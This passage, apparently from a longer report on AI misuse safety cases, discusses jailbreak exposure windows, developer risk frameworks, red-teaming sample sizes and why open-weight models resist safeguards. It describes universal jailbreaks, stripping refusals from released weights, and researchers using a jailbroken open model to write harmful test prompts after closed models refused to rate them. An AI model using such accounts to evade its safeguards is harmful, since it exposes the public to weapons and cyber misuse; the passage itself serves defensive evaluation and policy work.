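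The effort an attack takes is also the input that can change overnight. Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and the developer takes 30 days to block it. During that month every attacker can get through, and the expected number of extra successes is 2 × 30/365, or 0.16, which is almost as many as in a whole ordinary year. If the developer blocks the jailbreak within a day, the figure is about 0.005.

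This calculation spreads successes evenly over the year, but a real attempt takes weeks or months, so a short exposure would probably do less damage than calculated. Clymer and colleagues simulated the delay with their own example numbers. In their simulation, the yearly risk passed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who acted within one month would have been in time. They stress that one month is an arbitrary figure and would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

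### What developers and rules now require

The largest developers now publish parts of such an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. It covers misuse more narrowly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats, but approves of the decision to estimate both the absolute risk and the risk added to what other companies' models already create.

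OpenAI ties its safeguards to capability levels. *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions as a result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines these levels, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The levels determine when the company needs stronger protection, but "sufficiently" is a judgement, not a number like T. In its 2025 paper, Google DeepMind goes further in principle by aiming to make a safety case before deployment.

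Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept similar duties for their most capable models. They must define levels of risk in advance, elicit capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and use safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and hostile retraining. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators, but each company chooses the level of risk it will accept. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy rules that include the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

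FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a lower but more concrete bar. A model's safeguards must stop every known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds from reliably getting practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose this bar because other companies' defences already meet it. They say that a model that fails is proven to lack state-of-the-art security, but that passing does not prove a model secure and a full safety case would need much more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems. It suits that purpose because an official can check a pass or fail more easily than a long argument.

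Compared with the parts of a full claim, the present position is roughly this:

| Part of the claim | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Anthropic and OpenAI define levels of help to novices | A published test score that would trigger Anthropic's CB-2 level |
| Attack budget | Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of a break | Prices for attackers without FAR.AI's tools |
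| Adaptive testing | The EU Code requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaking | Adaptive attacks in the Minimal Standard |
| Access routes | Anthropic separates public from vetted access | Assurance that filters run on every route |
| Harm from one break | Anthropic has proposed a severity scale | An agreed scale, and a measure of real help in FAR.AI's test |
| Re-testing | FAR.AI plans new tests for each major release | A trigger for filter changes between releases |

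Not measuring how much a model's answers really help is a bigger problem than it once was. Jailbreaks used to make some models' answers worse, which gave a little extra protection. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable.

Outside review is also uneven. Many steps in the example safety case depend on "expert assessment", and a developer's own experts may be too generous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. A claim about biological weapons could have the same weakness. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested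 an external review of the August report but, as Mowshowitz notes, did not.

### Claims limited by a budget

Testing alone cannot show that no prompt will ever produce dangerous help, because no test can cover every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

A weaker claim about novices is enough. A developer can claim that few people with a stated budget will get through, and that the developer will notice and respond before those few do much harm. Similarly, a safe's rating gives the minutes an expert with certain tools would need to open it, and the owner relies on an alarm to bring someone within that time.

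Checking a claim of this kind is possible but takes many testers. If 50 red-teamers each spend a novice's full budget and all fail, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of similar attackers might still succeed. For the 200 attackers in the example, that means up to 12 breaks and 0.12 extra successful attacks a year. A bound ten times lower would take 500 red-teamers. The bound also assumes that attackers work alone, which stops being true once one of them posts a jailbreak online.

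Developers therefore also need measures that limit what an attacker gains from breaking the safeguards. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. In the example safety case, the developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a jailbreak may stop working long before a novice has finished. Measures outside the model can help even if every safeguard fails. If better checks on laboratory orders halved the added chance of success, they would halve the expected harm, however hard the safeguards are to break.

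Other measures help indirectly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky query, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. False alarms are less annoying because an innocent user still gets an answer, so the developer can use stricter filters. The fallback doesn't stop an attacker who has evaded detection.

### Downloadable models

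Most of these measures disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. A user can run the model without filters or retrain it to stop refusing. The developer has no accounts to ban and can't update or recall the copies. Once one skilled person removes the refusals and shares the result, everyone else needs to do little more than download it. In the worked example, the expected harm rises from 0.19 to 2 extra successes a year, and the developer can't lower it with a later fix.

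FAR.AI's own work shows that this is practical. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests. They had three other open-weight models rate the requests because closed models often refused.

A budget-limited safeguards claim therefore fails for downloadable models, unless removing the safeguards is so expensive that nobody likely to share the unprotected model would pay for it. Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data or erase it afterwards. Clymer and colleagues are doubtful about both, because much of the knowledge also has legitimate uses and researchers have found ways to undo the erasure.

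A developer who publishes a model's weights can still argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but this is harder to show than for a closed model. The capability test has to cover everything a user could do with the weights, including retraining on specialist data, and allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. If a better elicitation method appears a year after release, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its filters, but the developer of a downloadable model can only warn people. The measured capability therefore has to be well below the dangerous level.

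A developer might argue instead that a new release adds little because similar models are already available. This can be correct for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to a novice's chance of success together add a full percentage point, and none of the ten developers has to justify the total increase.

The remaining argument is that open models help defenders enough to offset the danger, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in important systems. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but leave it out of their safety case. The argument could succeed where the defences already work. If they don't exist yet, the developer is relying on others to build them before attackers use a model that nobody can withdraw.
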